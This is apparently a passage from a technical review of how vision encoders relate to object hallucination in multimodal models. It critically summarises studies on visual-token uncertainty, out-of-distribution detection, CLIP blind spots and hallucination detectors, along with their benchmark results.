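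Oh and Hwang used the score to select captions and training data, not to guide decoding. When they trained LLaVA's projector on the best-scoring 70% of its caption data, POPE accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 50.6% when they used all the data. Four other cut-offs gave between 50.1% and 51.8%. Guessing gives 50%, so one better result out of five is weak evidence that filtering helps.

### Visual tokens that shift easily

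Image-text similarity can be measured only after the generator has written some text, but the encoder's features can indicate a risk of error before then. Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, argue that generators invent objects partly because the encoder is uncertain about some image patches. They ran the encoder many times with random units switched off and measured how much each visual token varied. Higher variance was associated with more invented objects, with a statistically significant rank correlation.

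Because that takes up to 1,000 runs per picture, Seo and colleagues use a substitute:

1. Encode the picture and store its features.
2. Add faint noise to the pixels and adjust it over about 100 steps so that the features change as much as possible.
3. Measure how far each patch's features moved in the early layers, and combine the layers into one map.
4. Mark the patches that moved most.
5. Encode the original picture again, but prevent the marked tokens from influencing others in the middle layers.

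This is about five times faster than switching off units and gives a similar map. They also prove that the shift sets an upper limit on a token's uncertainty, so a small shift indicates low uncertainty, but a large one doesn't guarantee high uncertainty. The similarity between the two maps and the results support masking tokens with large shifts.

Seo and colleagues found that masking lowered both the uncertainty and the number of invented objects, and these effects were also statistically significant. This is better evidence than the correlation because they changed the tokens and observed the effect. It doesn't show that the marked patches were the ones the generator misdescribed. Masking could also hide a small, real object if its patches shift easily.

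*SHIELD* (2025) also traces invented objects to the encoder's sensitivity to small perturbations. It adds two other causes: features that overemphasize a few tokens, and a bias towards objects that dominate the pre-training data. To counter the overemphasis, it reweights visual tokens by their similarity to the words of a preliminary caption, which brings image-text similarity back into the generator's input.

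### An unfamiliar picture and a wrong answer

An operator can also run an OOD detector such as MCM on the pooled embedding before the language model answers, and send rejected pictures to a person. This requires a set of candidate labels. A service for pet owners can list the animals it covers, but a general assistant has no such list to define which pictures are out of distribution.

Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can't determine whether the generator's answer is right. If the labels are "dog", "cat" and "horse", a photograph of a tayra is OOD, but the generator can still correctly answer that it shows one animal. A clear photograph of a dog is in-distribution, but the generator may be wrong about which way the dog is facing. The OOD score is the same for every question about a picture, so it can't separate right answers about that picture from wrong ones, whereas a score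 for the generated sentence at least depends on the answer.

Multimodal models can also help the detector. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of asking a language model for negative labels by also showing it pictures. The method, MM-OOD, has two versions. For near-OOD images, it finds the picture closest to the average CLIP embedding of each known class, gives it to LLaVA with the class name, and asks for categories that look similar. For far-OOD images, a language model first proposes an unrelated label, an image generator draws it, and LLaVA uses the drawing to produce the final label. This version avoids pictures from known classes because they kept the proposals too close to those classes. CLIP-B/16 then scores test images with EOE's formula.

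The near-OOD test alternated between a set of 10 ImageNet classes and a set of 20 as the known classes. Average FPR95 was 4.51% for MM-OOD, 6.69% for EOE and 7.39% for MCM. Using the true names of the OOD classes gave 0.20%. However, the near-OOD version of MM-OOD needs labelled pictures of every known class, so it uses more information than EOE or MCM.

The far-OOD gains are smaller. Averaged over four collections (birds, cars, foods and pets), FPR95 was 1.43% for MM-OOD, 1.65% for EOE and 1.59% for the highest similarity to the known labels alone. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels, MM-OOD beat EOE by less than one percentage point at each setting, and its best FPR95 was 57.3%. Ming and colleagues measured 42.7% for MCM, which uses only the known labels, with the same encoder size and OOD collections. Adding LLaVA's proposed labels therefore seems to have made detection worse. Xu and colleagues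 used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and a stronger model might well propose better labels.

### Blind spots that the score shares

An encoder's similarity score can't reliably catch a generative model's mistake if the encoder makes the same mistake. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for such mistakes by comparing CLIP-L/14 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They collected pairs of images whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

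A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so random guessing scores about 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the multimodal models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%.

CLIP may still be able to tell two pictures apart when their embeddings have a high cosine. At a cosine of 0.95, the embeddings are 0.32 apart, and a difference of 0.03 in their cosines with a text would be enough to choose between them confidently. Tong, Liu and colleagues therefore also tested whether encoders could match each picture in a pair with its own description. They grouped the differences between paired pictures into nine kinds, with 15 pairs each. The table gives the share of pairs matched correctly.

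| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | All nine kinds | Counting | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| MetaCLIP-H/14 | 80.6% | 25.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| EVA02, 5 billion parameters | 82.0% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| SigLIP SO400M | 82.0% | 37.8% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| DFN-H/14 | 83.4% | 39.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

The later encoders did better overall, but they had an advantage because the pairs were ones that CLIP-L/14 in particular confuses. Most of the clear gains were in colour and the state of objects. Higher resolution didn't help consistently. One pair changes the score for a single category by 6.7 points, so small differences within a category mean little.

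LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of difference as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Each correlation is based on only nine data points, but the pattern fits the idea that generators inherit the encoder's weaknesses. DINOv2 features can supply some of what CLIP's lack in a generator. When Tong, Liu and colleagues alternated visual tokens from both encoders, the original LLaVA's score rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 24.7% to 28.0%. Only the last of these scores is better than guessing, so the original LLaVA may have improved only because it stopped giving the same answer to both pictures.

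Researchers have since tried to repair the encoder. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that bringing CLIP-B/16's embeddings closer to DINOv2's raised its score on the matching test from 12.6% to 15.6%, or four more pairs out of 135. *un²CLIP* (2025) raised the average for several encoders, and raised SigLIP's result on counting from 33.3% to 46.7%, or two more pairs out of 15. These gains are modest, and they provide little evidence about the newest encoders and generators, which are considerably stronger than the models of 2023.

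Earlier studies cited by Tong, Liu and colleagues found that CLIP also treats a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. "A dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" may get nearly the same cosine similarity with a picture, so guided decoding can't choose between them. Deng and colleagues' method clearly failed only on questions about spatial arrangement, where it did worse than greedy decoding. They attribute this to CLIP's weakness at representing relations.

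CLIPN found that CLIP also handles negation poorly. Checking each noun could make this worse. If a generator correctly writes that there are no cars in the street, the noun "cars" will have a low cosine similarity with the image and lower the sentence's score.

### Does the encoder add to the generator's own confidence?

In the ablation of CLIP-guided decoding, adding CLIP similarity to likelihood cut the share of faulty descriptions on COCO from 45.1% to 29.7%, while adding likelihood to similarity made almost no difference. The experiment measures which sentences the method selects, but it doesn't test whether a user could predict more accurately that a given answer is wrong.

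Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSCAN*, come closer to that question. They trained a small network to detect answers that conflict with the picture, using three kinds of input from the generator:

- the probability, entropy and internal features of each word in the answer
- the encoder's patch features
- the visual tokens after the projector or its equivalent.

The tests used InstructBLIP, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL. A larger multimodal model labelled the answers as faithful or not, and its labels matched human labels on 95% to 99% of the samples that people checked.

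The signals from the words were a strong baseline on their own, while the visual features alone were generally weak. Adding patch features helped considerably on POPE, whose questions are about whether an object is present. The gains were small or inconsistent on two sets of more varied questions. On questions with false premises, such as one about the colour of earrings nobody is wearing, patch features helped generators with weaker vision more than those with stronger vision.

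These results suggest that the encoder adds most when the error is one of perception. They come from a detector that was trained on labelled answers and transfers poorly between datasets. Its AUROC was between 68.5% and 82.9% when it was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, but between 39.3% and 75.9% when it was tested on a different one.

FaithSCAN also uses raw features rather than image-text similarity. There seems to be no published test of whether a calibrated CLIP similarity improves on the generator's own confidence in an answer. Such a test would need answers labelled right or wrong, and would compare the ECE and AUROC of the generator's confidence with those of a score that combines this confidence with the CLIP similarity. It should report results for yes-or-no questions about objects separately from results for questions about counting, position and negation,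 where the encoder helps least.
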